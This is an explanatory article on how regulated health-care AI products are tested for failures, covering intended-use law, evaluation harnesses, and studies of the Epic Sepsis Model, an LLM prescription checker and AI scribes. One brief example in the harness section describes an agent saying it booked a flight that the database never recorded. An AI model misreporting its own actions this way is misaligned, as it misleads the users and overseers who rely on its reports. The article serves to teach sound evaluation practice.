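# Testing regulated AI products for failures while they are being built

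## What a regulated AI product is and how it is tested

Regulated AI products are AI systems whose makers or users must answer to a public authority for how safely those systems work. Many are used in health care, where they read scans, warn staff about sepsis, write up consultations or renew prescriptions. Others are used in banking, where supervisors hold a bank responsible for the models it relies on. These products differ from ordinary software mainly because their makers or users must produce evidence, much of it from tests.

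### Inside and outside device law

In health care the duty starts from a product's intended use, meaning the purpose, users and setting its maker states for it. Regulators judge the product against that use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regards software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease. According to the FDA's *Step 1*, part of an online guide for software makers, intended use is the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. A company's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution can all be evidence of that intent.

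One product can therefore be a medical device while another with identical functions is not. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance from the UK's medicines and devices regulator, gives the example of an ambient scribe, an AI note-taker that listens to a consultation and drafts a summary for the clinician to correct. The scribe is not a medical device if its maker sells it as help with paperwork, but it is one if the maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A general disclaimer ("this product is not for diagnosis") does not exempt the product if the maker's website or sales material implies the opposite.

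American law makes a similar distinction for software that advises clinicians. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), such software is exempt from device law only if it analyses no medical images or body signals, works from ordinary medical information, supports a professional's judgement without directing it, and lets the professional check the basis of its advice. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that estimates a patient's future heart risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It does intend to oversee the same program if it predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. Sepsis alarms and software that gives its recommendations to patients are devices.

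The MHRA's *Crafting an intended purpose* (2023) requires the legal manufacturer of a regulated product to design, test and monitor it and to document the case for its safety. The intended-purpose statement describes what the product does, who benefits from it, who uses it and where. It should be clear enough for a reader to work out what evidence the manufacturer must provide.

Regulation does not guarantee good testing. In *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare*, Tobey, Carr and colleagues (2026) cite a medical summit report that found that many health AI tools fall outside FDA oversight, and that FDA clearance does not necessarily require proof that patients do better. They also think some makers of mental health chatbots probably avoid the FDA by calling their products wellness tools. An AI scribe that leaves out a drug allergy is just as dangerous whether or not it is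 marketed as a product the FDA regulates.

### One test case, from input to verdict

An evaluation harness is the apparatus for testing a product over and over: the test cases, the software that runs the product on them, the graders, the pass marks and the stored results. (Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the AI company, keeps the word "harness" for the running software and calls a collection of cases a suite.)

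In an invented test case for an ambient scribe, the developers script a three-minute consultation in which a woman, while talking about her son's ear infection, mentions that penicillin once made her own face swell. Actors record it. The case file contains the recording and two requirements: the saved note must list her penicillin allergy, and it must list no other allergy. The second is included because a team that tests only for missing allergies may end up with a scribe that invents them. The file also states which fault is being tested and how serious it would be, and includes a correct note written by a doctor. Anthropic recommends including such a reference solution because running the graders on it shows that the case can be passed and that the graders work.

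The harness starts a clean copy of the product, with nothing left over from earlier runs, and plays it the recording. A language model can produce a different note each time, so the harness repeats this five times, and each attempt is called a trial. For every trial, it stores a transcript, which is a full record of what the product did, and the outcome, which is the state of the system at the end. The two can differ. A booking agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation, and a scribe may show the allergy on screen but never save it.

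Graders then check the note. A few lines of code check whether "penicillin" is in the allergy field. A model grader, which is a language model that scores another model's output, compares the note with the words spoken and looks for statements that nobody made. Anthropic advises using code wherever it is sufficient, because it is cheap to run and repeatable, and using model graders for what code cannot judge. Human experts check that the model graders' scores agree with their own.

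Suppose the product records the allergy in four of the five trials. Whether it passes depends on the pass mark, and for a dangerous omission the developers might reasonably require five out of five. That standard is stricter than it looks, because a product that succeeds on 90% of trials will pass all five only 59% of the time. Under that standard the product fails here, and the harness saves the result with the product version, the five notes and each grader's mark.

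After the developers fix the fault, they keep the case as a regression test, which they rerun after each change to check that what worked before still works. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, proposes a frozen set of such tests, built from core tasks and past failures. Developers would rerun the set after a new model version, a change to the prompts or to the way the product retrieves documents, or a major update to those documents. The new output would have to meet the same requirements as the old, but need not match it word for word. The framework is more a proposal than a finding, since it draws on earlier research and on experience with one assistant in a clinical research platform. For American device makers, such reruns can have legal weight, because a predetermined change control plan authorised by the FDA lists the changes a maker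 may make later and the tests each change must pass.

The harness can be wrong. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which AI agents reproduce published research results. A researcher then found that the grading rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous and that nobody could reproduce some of the tasks exactly. With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive setup around the model, the score rose to 95%. These problems made a good product look bad. In medicine, a lenient grader is the greater worry, because it passes bad notes and people have little reason to reread notes that passed. Anthropic sensibly has staff read the transcripts regularly to catch grading errors.

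### Errors, failure modes and harms

In the allergy case, the scribe made an error once in five trials. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) defines an error as any inaccurate output. It would also count a correct output that rests on a flawed basis, such as a correct diagnosis from a skin cancer detector that responded to a surgeon's pen marks instead of the lesion. A failure mode is a distinct way of going wrong that recurs under particular conditions. For example, the scribe might tend to drop allergies that patients mention in passing.

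Harm means "injury or damage to the health of people", a definition that *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Kale, Hogg and colleagues, 2024) takes from the international standard on device risk. The dropped allergy causes harm only if somebody later prescribes penicillin and the patient reacts. A doctor who rereads the note may catch the omission before then. Harm can also arise without any error. As *From model failure to system harm* points out, a technically correct output can be hazardous when its alarm threshold does not suit the clinic.

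Because harm depends on much besides the product, testers usually grade severity, which is how much harm a failure could do if nobody caught it. Engineers often combine severity with two other scores, one for how often the failure occurs and one for how hard it is to detect. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* gives an example in which a hardware failure scores 1 for occurrence, 5 for severity and 1 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to a risk number of 5. A model that is not robust scores 3, 8 and 10, for a risk number of 240. The scores are judgements, and Liu and colleagues warn that this kind of analysis can be incomplete and hard to reproduce, but it does make a team write down which failures worry it most.

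### Two products, each right on 970 of 1,000 cases

Two hypothetical products sort patients' messages into emergencies and routine matters. The test set has 1,000 messages, 60 of them emergencies. Each product sorts 970 correctly, an accuracy of 97%.

| | Emergencies flagged | Emergencies missed | Routine messages flagged | Routine messages left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 60 | 0 | 30 | 910 |
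| Product B | 30 | 30 | 0 | 940 |

Sensitivity is the share of true emergencies that a product flags. Product A flags 60 of 60 (100%), and Product B flags 30 of 60 (50%). Specificity is the share of routine messages that a product does not flag, which is 910 of 940 (about 97%) for A and 100% for B. Accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind of message is. Only 60 of the 1,000 messages are emergencies, so they have little effect on accuracy, and a product that called every message routine would still be 94% accurate.

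Many products give each case a score, and staff see an alert when the score passes a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more emergencies but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate (1 minus specificity) at every cut-off. The area under the curve, or AUROC, summarizes it in one number. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen emergency scores higher than a randomly chosen routine message, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

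Product B's row in the table is compatible with any AUROC from 0.5 to 1. If its 30 missed emergencies score just under the cut-off and above every routine message, the AUROC is 1 and lowering the cut-off fixes the problem. If they score below every routine message, the AUROC is 0.5 and no sensible cut-off will catch them. So a developer needs both the counts at the chosen cut-off and the AUROC. Neither shows what the missed messages were about, so somebody also has to read and sort the 30 errors.

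| Failure mode | Severity | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment request flagged as an emergency | Low | 19 | 0 |
| Repeat prescription request flagged as an emergency | Low | 11 | 0 |
| Heart attack described without the word "pain", left as routine | High | 0 | 21 |
| Stroke signs reported by a relative, left as routine | High | 0 | 9 |

Product A wastes some of a nurse's time, but Product B could kill people. Product B's developers can also see from the table where to start. They need to collect more messages about pressure, breathlessness or a heavy arm, change the product, and run the test again. Sorting errors this way also works for an AI scribe, whose notes can be wrong in dozens of ways that can't be recorded as a simple yes or no.

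Real products have similar weaknesses. Liu and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for cases where a system performs poorly in a subgroup but the overall figure doesn't show it. Kale and colleagues mention AI systems that missed highly displaced fractures, which they class as "inhuman errors". A reviewer who checks only the cases that people find difficult could overlook such errors.

Failure-surfacing evaluation is testing designed to find and classify the ways a product goes wrong, rather than to estimate how often it is right. A random hundred messages from the set above would include about two of the heart attacks that Product B misses, too few to reveal a pattern, so testers write or collect such cases on purpose. Because the resulting set is deliberately difficult, the pass rate on it does not estimate how the product will perform in ordinary use.

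### When, what and who

Testers look for failures and measure accuracy both during development and afterwards, though people often assume that the first happens only during development and the second only afterwards.

| | Records accuracy | Records failures |
|---|---|---|
| During development | Score each new version on the same labelled cases | Rerun cases built around known failure modes after each change |
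| After development | Compare the finished product with known answers, usually on past records | Audit the finished product for failure modes and their severity |

The top row is parallel evaluation, which the team builds and runs during development, so the results can change the product. The bottom left cell is post-hoc accuracy review. A test is not more informative just because it is run earlier. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, on testing coding agents, compares end-to-end scores to exam marks, because when a score drops, the developers typically cannot tell from it whether the agent misread a prompt or skipped a check. Tests of specific behaviours are meant to identify which it was. A late test can also provide more than a percentage. For example, the audit that Liu and colleagues propose can examine a finished product for its worst mistakes.

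McAlister, Gonzales and Huberty (2025), in *Rethinking AI Workflows*, argue that digital health companies rely too much on efficiency and technical accuracy and should evaluate a product throughout its life. They base this largely on professional experience and do not compare companies that follow the advice with companies that don't.

Developers who test against the same cases for months during development will tune the product to them, even if they don't mean to. The usual safeguard is a locked test set, which developers never see and testers use only for a final measurement. But the test set may not resemble real clinical cases. Shadow mode, also called a silent trial, addresses this by running the product on live cases while hiding its output from the people giving care. Zhou recommends it for high-risk uses. Testers can use shadow mode to record either accuracy or failures, before launch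 or before a later update.

It also matters who does the testing. Developers can fix the failures they find, but they have a release date to meet. Zhou would therefore divide the work between the development team, an independent testing group and experts in the field, and would settle in advance which results block a release. A hospital cannot rewrite the algorithm, but it can test it on its own patients and decide where and on whom to use it. Its results may differ considerably from the vendor's. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* reports that the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning tool, had an AUROC of 0.63 in an outside evaluation, compared with the vendor's reported 0.76 to 0.83. An outside evaluation changes the patients and the setting as well as the tester, so such a gap does not prove that the vendor was careless, but it gives buyers a good reason to ask which patients the vendor's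 figure came from.

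## Sepsis alerts and medication checks reviewed after the fact

Hundreds of American hospitals were already using the Epic Sepsis Model when outside researchers reported a low AUROC for it. It has since become the standard example of a health AI product that did badly in a post-hoc accuracy review. A British study from December 2025 also used past records, to test a language model that reviews patients' prescriptions. A clinician read every output, and the researchers sorted the errors by cause. No GP practice was using the prescription checker, so its errors didn't reach any patients.

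### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the body's organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals have it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise as it develops. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems, which released a sepsis prediction model in 2018 to help staff catch the condition sooner. The company had built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

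The first version is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts from the patient's record and turns the total into a score from 0 to 100. It recalculates the score every 15 or 20 minutes throughout a hospital stay. Each hospital chooses the score that sets off an alert. Epic suggested a cut-off between 5 and 8, and Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, chose 6.

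Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the scores with the records of 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%. This outside evaluation, mentioned earlier, found an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's cut-off, the published totals give the following results.

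| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases and raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays. About one in eight alerts was for a patient with sepsis. The model's overall accuracy comes to 80%, compared with the 93% that a model that never raised an alert would have had.

Doctors were also looking for sepsis themselves, so a correct alert was useful only if they had not already noticed it. Wong, Otles and colleagues therefore counted the septic patients whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. There were 183, or one for every 38 stays with an alert, which is few given how much attention the alerts took from staff. The totals do not show what the 1,709 septic patients whom the model missed had in common.

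### How the answer key and the clock change the score

To measure accuracy, researchers need a label recording whether each patient had sepsis, but there is no agreed way to assign one. Epic used billing codes, so a stay counted as sepsis if the hospital had billed it as sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told the University of Michigan that billing habits differ between hospitals and departments and don't reliably show who was ill.

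Epic had also defined the start of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In Singh's view, the model had therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes fail to do. If nobody noticed a patient's sepsis, the hospital probably never billed for it, so a low score for that patient would count as correct. Singh objected to Epic's definition, which he thought was of little use to hospitals or patients, rather than to its calculations.

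The Michigan study changed both the hospital and the label, so it cannot show how much of the gap came from each. In a later study, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) varied only the label. They ran a revised version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, and evaluated the same scores against three widely used definitions of sepsis.

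| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

A vendor could correctly quote 0.94 and a critic 0.85. The choice of patients also affects the AUROC. About two-thirds of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. They are easy to rank below patients with sepsis, which raises the AUROC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the Sepsis-3 AUROC was only 0.75.

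Timing can inflate accuracy even when the label is sound. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 3:00 and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. The model takes in the antibiotic order, and at 3:20 its score jumps from 4 to 9, triggering an alert. At 3:55 the patient's test results and vital signs meet the formal definition of sepsis. A reviewer would later count the alert as a success because it came 35 minutes before sepsis, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis and learned nothing from the alert.

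Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, call this label leakage because the model's inputs contain traces of the answer. They measured its effect on the first Epic model in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. They kept the patients, scores and definition of sepsis the same and changed only the time at which they stopped counting scores.

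| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A sign of treatment meant an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that rises in severe illness. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the definition of sepsis. Blood cultures made the most difference. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first culture order, the AUROC was 0.53.

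The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) compared this performance to a coin toss and suggested the tool might be "cribbing doctors' suspicions". That reading is fair, with two reservations. A lactate order doesn't prove that a doctor suspected sepsis, so the strictest test may exclude some useful scores. The model also has less information early in a stay, which may explain part of the drop. Even so, a developer who reported 0.87 for this model would mostly have been describing how closely its scores followed what doctors already suspected.

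### Later validations and Epic's revised model

Other hospitals got similar results with the first version. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65. The results varied far more between hospitals than chance would explain. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes one pattern behind the variation: the model did worse in the hospitals that would seem to need it most, those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

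Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, which combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed it through 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. While the new version sent the alerts, the old one kept scoring the same patients in the background. The new version did better at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the researchers counted only scores from before doctors acted, the new version's AUROCs were still 0.80 to 0.90.

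The 2021 result therefore does not apply to the current version, but it is still relevant to hospitals that have not switched. Epic told the researchers that 95 health care organisations were using the second version in August 2025 and more than 100 were still using the first.

The new version still raises many false alarms. When the cut-off was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. The cut-off that caught 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases than expected. In Michigan, the researchers also had to exclude 30% of the sepsis cases because those patients met the definition within an hour and before a blood count was available. Epic advises against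 relying on the model's scores in that situation.

A product already in use can affect the outcomes used to evaluate it. The Sepsis-3 definition, which this study used, requires a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which can help the patient count as a sepsis case and make the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis rates had not changed after the new version went live, which is reassuring but doesn't rule it out. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model in shadow mode, before their hospitals had decided whether to use it. Their results still depended on what they counted as a doctor's first suspicion. Counting only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order made no difference under Sepsis-3, but counting only those from before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from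 0.89 to 0.75.

### A language model checks NHS prescriptions

The advice in a medication review can be wrong in many more ways than a sepsis alert, which is either right or wrong. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) set out to record these errors in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*. They gave gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had released in August 2025, the coded medical histories of patients in Cheshire and Merseyside in north-west England. The model had to list any medication problems that needed action and say exactly what to do about them. It could not look anything up or ask for more information.

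This study also lacked a reliable answer key. The team had hoped to use the codes that GPs enter after a medication review, but these turned out to be almost uninformative. In the three months after a review, 30.8% of medications changed when the GP had recorded finding an issue and 30.2% when the GP had recorded finding none. The team instead asked an experienced clinician who had played no part in building the system to judge every case.

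The team sampled 300 patients. A hundred met a recognised warning sign of risky prescribing, such as a beta blocker given to someone with asthma, and another hundred were similar patients with none of the signs. The team drew the last hundred from the wider group without warning signs, choosing 50 that the system had flagged and 50 that it had not. They excluded 23 records with data problems, which left 277 patients. The team chose this mix to bring out failures, so the rates below do not describe an ordinary GP's list.

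The clinician decided that 206 of the 277 patients had a problem that needed action. The system flagged all 206, a sensitivity of 100%, and did not flag 59 of the other 71, a specificity of 83.1%. A study that checked only the flags would have reported 96% accuracy. But the system identified all the problems correctly in only 121 of the 206 patients, and it proposed the right action in only 71 of those 121. Including the 59 patients it correctly did not flag, the whole output was right for 130 of the 277 patients, or 46.9%.

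The 100% is somewhat suspect because the clinician saw the system's answer while judging each case, which makes it easy to agree with the answer and overlook whatever it left out. Normand and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by running the system ten times on each patient. It flagged a patient again 96.4% of the time if it had done so at first, but when it had first found nothing wrong, it repeated that result only 62.9% of the time. They calculated that a system this inconsistent should match an independent judge on at most about 88% of patients, yet the clinician agreed with it on 95.7%. They attribute at least that difference to the clinician having seen the system's answer first.

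### Why the medication reviews went wrong

The researchers found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them by cause.

| Failure reason | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence when facts were missing | 51 | Advised withholding methotrexate, a drug that specialists manage, without consulting the specialist |
| Applying a guideline without regard to the patient | 49 | Advised restarting every heart drug that a very frail 80-year-old had stopped |
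| Misunderstanding how British health care works | 30 | Treated two tablet strengths that make up one dose as a duplicate |
| Getting a fact wrong | 25 | Stated that a brand of angina tablet contained clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots |
| Right goal, unsafe route to it | 23 | Advised stopping amitriptyline at once instead of reducing it gradually |

Of the 178 failures, only 25 were factual errors. The other 153 were failures to adapt medical knowledge to the circumstances.

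The tablet-strength example concerned a 56-year-old woman with several illnesses. Her doctor wanted her to take 3.75 mg a day of ramipril, a blood pressure drug. No single tablet contains that amount, so her record listed two prescriptions, one for 2.5 mg tablets and one for 1.25 mg tablets. The system treated these as a duplicate prescription that made her dose too high. It recommended stopping the smaller tablet, which would have cut her dose by a third, although its instructions included a warning that doctors often combine tablets in this way.

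Normand and colleagues conclude that giving such a system more drug knowledge would not fix most of its failures. Their comparison of models partly supports this. A version of Google's Gemma with extra medical training did better than the ordinary version, but both scored far below gpt-oss-120b, which has no special medical training.

It would be wrong, though, to read the ratio of six to one as a fact about language models in general.

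The records contained only coded entries, so the system had no access to the free-text notes in which a GP might have explained a decision. Its instructions also encouraged decisiveness and ruled out a bare referral to a specialist as an answer. The clinician then marked it down for changing specialists' drugs without consulting them. Normand and colleagues accept that the instructions may have contributed to the overconfidence. Different instructions and fuller records might have produced a different mix of failures.

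The clinician also graded how much harm each failure would do if somebody followed the advice without checking it. About 48% of the failures would have done no harm, 44% mild harm, and 7.5% moderate harm, which includes cases where the patient needs further treatment. One could have done severe harm, because the system advised stopping verapamil, a heart drug, immediately, without first establishing why the patient was taking it. None seemed likely to be fatal. But medication reviews mostly concern long-term drugs, so the same kinds of failure could do more damage in an emergency department. The system also did worse with more complicated patients. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average score was 0.83 for patients on no more than four medications and 0.65 for those on 15 or more.

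### Whether tests before release could have found these faults

Bellibatlu (2026) proposes a set of checks called *RISED* for testing a model before release. He argues that a model can have an excellent AUROC and still be unfit for use, and demonstrates this with a classifier that scores 0.961. The checks cover whether a model's decisions stay the same after trivial changes to the data, whether it works equally well for different groups, how much its decisions depend on the exact cut-off, whether its scores follow medical need, and whether it is fast and explainable enough to use.

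The check on trivial changes uses a measure called the perturbation flip rate. A perturbation is a small change to a patient's data that should not alter the patient's medical condition, such as recording a blood test in different units. The flip rate is the share of patients for whom the change reverses the model's decision:

PFR(φ, τ) = (1/n) × Σ 1[ d(xᵢ) ≠ d(φ(xᵢ)) ]

Here n is the number of patients, xᵢ is the data for patient i, and φ is the perturbation. The decision d is "flag" if the model's score is at or above the cut-off τ, and "don't flag" otherwise. The term after the summation sign is 1 if the perturbation changes the decision for patient i, and 0 if it doesn't.

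Bellibatlu tested the classifier on 2,000 patients. Adding random noise at a 10% scale reversed the decision for about 202 of them, a flip rate of 10.1%. Noise at a 5% scale gave a rate of 9.8%, and raising every patient's age by 5% or 6% gave rates of 2.5% and 3.4%. The classifier failed because the average of the four rates, 6.4%, was above the 5% limit.

The classifier also failed the check on cut-offs, because moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.1 changed the decision for 19.9% of patients, above the 10% limit. This is weak evidence of a problem with the classifier, since anyone who lowers a cut-off that far wants to flag more patients, and moving it by only 0.05 in either direction changed no more than 2% of decisions. The check on different groups was inconclusive.

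These verdicts depend heavily on the author's choices. Bellibatlu acknowledges that no published evidence supports the 5% limit for flip rates, and the classifier would have passed with a limit of 10%. The perturbations are also debatable. Adding 5% to the age of a 60-year-old makes the patient 63, which is a real difference in risk rather than a quirk of record-keeping. The patients were artificial too, and Bellibatlu calculated their outcomes from the same data the classifier used, which nearly guaranteed a high AUROC.

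A comparison between models is better evidence for the measure. On the same artificial patients, a simple logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.963 and an average flip rate of 2.7%. A buyer looking only at AUROC could not have told the two models apart, although small changes flipped one model's output more than twice as often as the other's. But a low flip rate does not prove that a model is good, since a model that never flags anybody has a flip rate of zero. On real hospital data, a model with an AUROC of just 0.636 had a flip rate of 0.04%.

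RISED would probably have missed the main fault in the first Epic model, because none of its checks measures whether an alert comes before the doctor acts. Kamran and colleagues' method does, and it requires only timestamped past records, so a developer can use it before release. A tester could also adapt the flip rate by deleting the antibiotic order from a patient's record and scoring the patient again. The patient is just as ill, so if the alert disappears, the model was relying on the doctor's decision.

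The medication checker's instability would have been even easier to detect. Given the same data again, it flagged 37% of the patients it had not flagged the first time. Running each case several times, as a basic evaluation harness does, is enough to reveal this.

Some of its other faults would have been easier to anticipate than others. The instructions mentioned combined tablets, palliative care and frailty, so the team had foreseen several of the failure modes that later appeared, but they had no set of test cases to show whether the warnings worked. Inventing a dozen patients on two strengths of the same drug would have taken little effort. Automatic checks against an official drug dictionary could catch false statements about what a tablet contains. A developer would have been less likely to think of the patient whose record showed two similar blood pressure drugs only because one had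 been out of stock.

### What a late review can and cannot do

Cases like the out-of-stock drug are the best reason to review real records. Real records contain shortages, odd billing habits and half-finished changes of treatment that few people would think to put in an invented case. Outside reviewers also bring different assumptions. Epic's researchers and Michigan's looked at the same kind of data, but only the Michigan team asked whether a billing code was a sensible definition of sepsis.

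Developers can then use the findings to improve the system. Normand and colleagues published 45 short case descriptions covering the failures they found, and a developer could turn each one into a regression test. They could not do this themselves because they lost access to the records less than a month after finalizing the system's design. Their review therefore came too late to improve the system they were studying, though it found the faults in time to protect patients.

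The review of the Epic model also came too late for patients. Epic released the model in 2018, the Michigan results appeared in 2021, and the revised version followed in 2022. In the months that Wong, Otles and colleagues examined, one hospital system had 6,128 stays with a false alarm. Those figures don't show how many patients were harmed, since doctors were treating sepsis with or without the alerts. But staff had already spent time on the false alarms before the results were published.

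A hospital can get much of the same information before any doctor receives an alert, as Mass General Brigham did. For more than five months, it ran its copy of the revised model on every adult patient without showing clinicians the scores. Dutta and colleagues found that at one reasonable cut-off the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, and that staff would have to assess about nine patients for each case they found.

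## How AI note-takers are tested for errors

The reviews of the sepsis model and the prescription checker came too late to change the versions they examined. Makers of AI scribes can more easily test early, because a doctor can compare a note with the consultation transcript line by line without waiting to learn what happened to the patient. The doctor can repeat the comparison each time the developers change the product.

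### CREOLA's line-by-line check

Tortus AI, which makes an AI scribe, built a platform called CREOLA to test AI note-takers for errors. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes 18 experiments with it. All seven authors worked for Tortus. In a typical experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote notes from 25 transcripts of acted GP consultations, and doctors checked the notes for hallucinations (sentences that the transcript does not support) and omissions (clinically relevant sentences in the transcript that the note leaves out).

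Two doctors checked each note, while the platform highlighted the closest matching sentences in the transcript. They called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and minor otherwise. A senior clinician settled disagreements. Tortus paid the 50 doctors who took part £5 a note, so the labels for one experiment cost about £250 before the senior review. Across all 18 experiments, the doctors found the following.

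| | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (44% of hallucinations) |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (17% of omissions) |

The two error rates are not directly comparable, because a transcript contains greetings and small talk that no note should include. The notes averaged about 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions each. Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was much more likely than an omission to be major. But major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one, so a team that looked only for hallucinations would have missed most of the major errors.

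Of the 191 hallucinations, 82 were fabrications, meaning details that nobody had mentioned. Another 56 were negations, where the note contradicted a relevant fact, such as recording no chest pain for a patient who had complained of it. The rest mixed up unrelated topics or gave a cause that nobody had stated. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of the note that lists next steps for colleagues and patients.

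The team then graded risk by combining how often an error occurred with how much harm it could do, from inconvenience to one patient up to the deaths of several. On this scale, an error rate below 1% is "very low". One error in 25 notes is a rate of 4%, so an experiment of this size cannot show that an error rate is very low. The test also starts from a written transcript, so it cannot detect a drug name that the scribe misheard.

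### Which changes helped and which did harm

After each experiment the developers changed the instructions or the workflow and ran the test again.

| Experiments compared | What changed | Hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 8 | New note template and more detailed style rules | 4 to 1 (major only) | 24 to 10 | 114 to 74 |
| 3 and 5 | Model first extracted a list of facts, then wrote the note from it | 9 to 54 | 24 to 47 | 114 to 188 |
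| 6 and 11 | Clearer headings and style rules for notes in a structured data format | 4 to 3 | 61 to 0 | 130 to 54 |

The instructions in experiment 3 warned the model that "every decision you take is life or death". Experiment 8 replaced the warning with specific orders, such as to record important negative findings, to give the dose and frequency of every medicine, and always to state whether the patient had drug allergies. Asgari and colleagues aimed to change one thing at a time, but these two versions differ in too many ways to tell which edit helped. The fall from four major hallucinations to one could also be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would produce at most one of the five major hallucinations about 19% of the time.

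Extracting the facts first made the notes much worse. One likely reason is that the model wrote the final note from a list that had already lost or distorted parts of the conversation. The team rejected the change. Without parallel evaluation, a developer relying on intuition might well have released it, since extracting the facts first sounds like a sensible precaution.

Experiment 11 produced no major omissions in 25 notes, but a scribe that left something major out of 11% of its notes would still get this result about one time in 20.

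Asgari and colleagues describe their best results as "sub-human" error rates, comparing them with an earlier study that found one error and four omissions per human-written note. When their own clinicians wrote notes from the transcripts, the clinicians hallucinated slightly more than the model but omitted less, which supports the claim for hallucinations but not for omissions.

### From free notes to a list of failure modes

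A category such as "fabrication" is useful for comparing versions but too broad to help a developer decide what to fix. Developers need a list of specific failure modes, which they compile by reading the notes.

Suppose a team picks 100 of a scribe's notes at random and reads each beside its transcript. The reader writes a short comment on every fault, such as "lists Prozac, but she corrected herself and said Lexapro". The reader does not choose from a list of categories, because a list makes it easy to overlook faults that nobody has thought of. The team then groups the comments by fault, names each group, counts the notes affected, and asks a clinician to grade the severity. The result might look like this, with invented counts.

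| Failure mode | Notes affected | Severity | Regression test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination findings appear under the patient's history | 14 | Low | Findings from a scripted examination must appear under the right heading |
| Risks of surgery missing from the note | 6 | High | The note must list all four risks that the surgeon names |
| Relative's illness recorded as the patient's | 3 | High | A mother mentions her own asthma, and her son's note must not list it |
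| Drug name kept after the patient corrected it | 1 | High | The patient says Prozac, then Lexapro, and the note must list only Lexapro |

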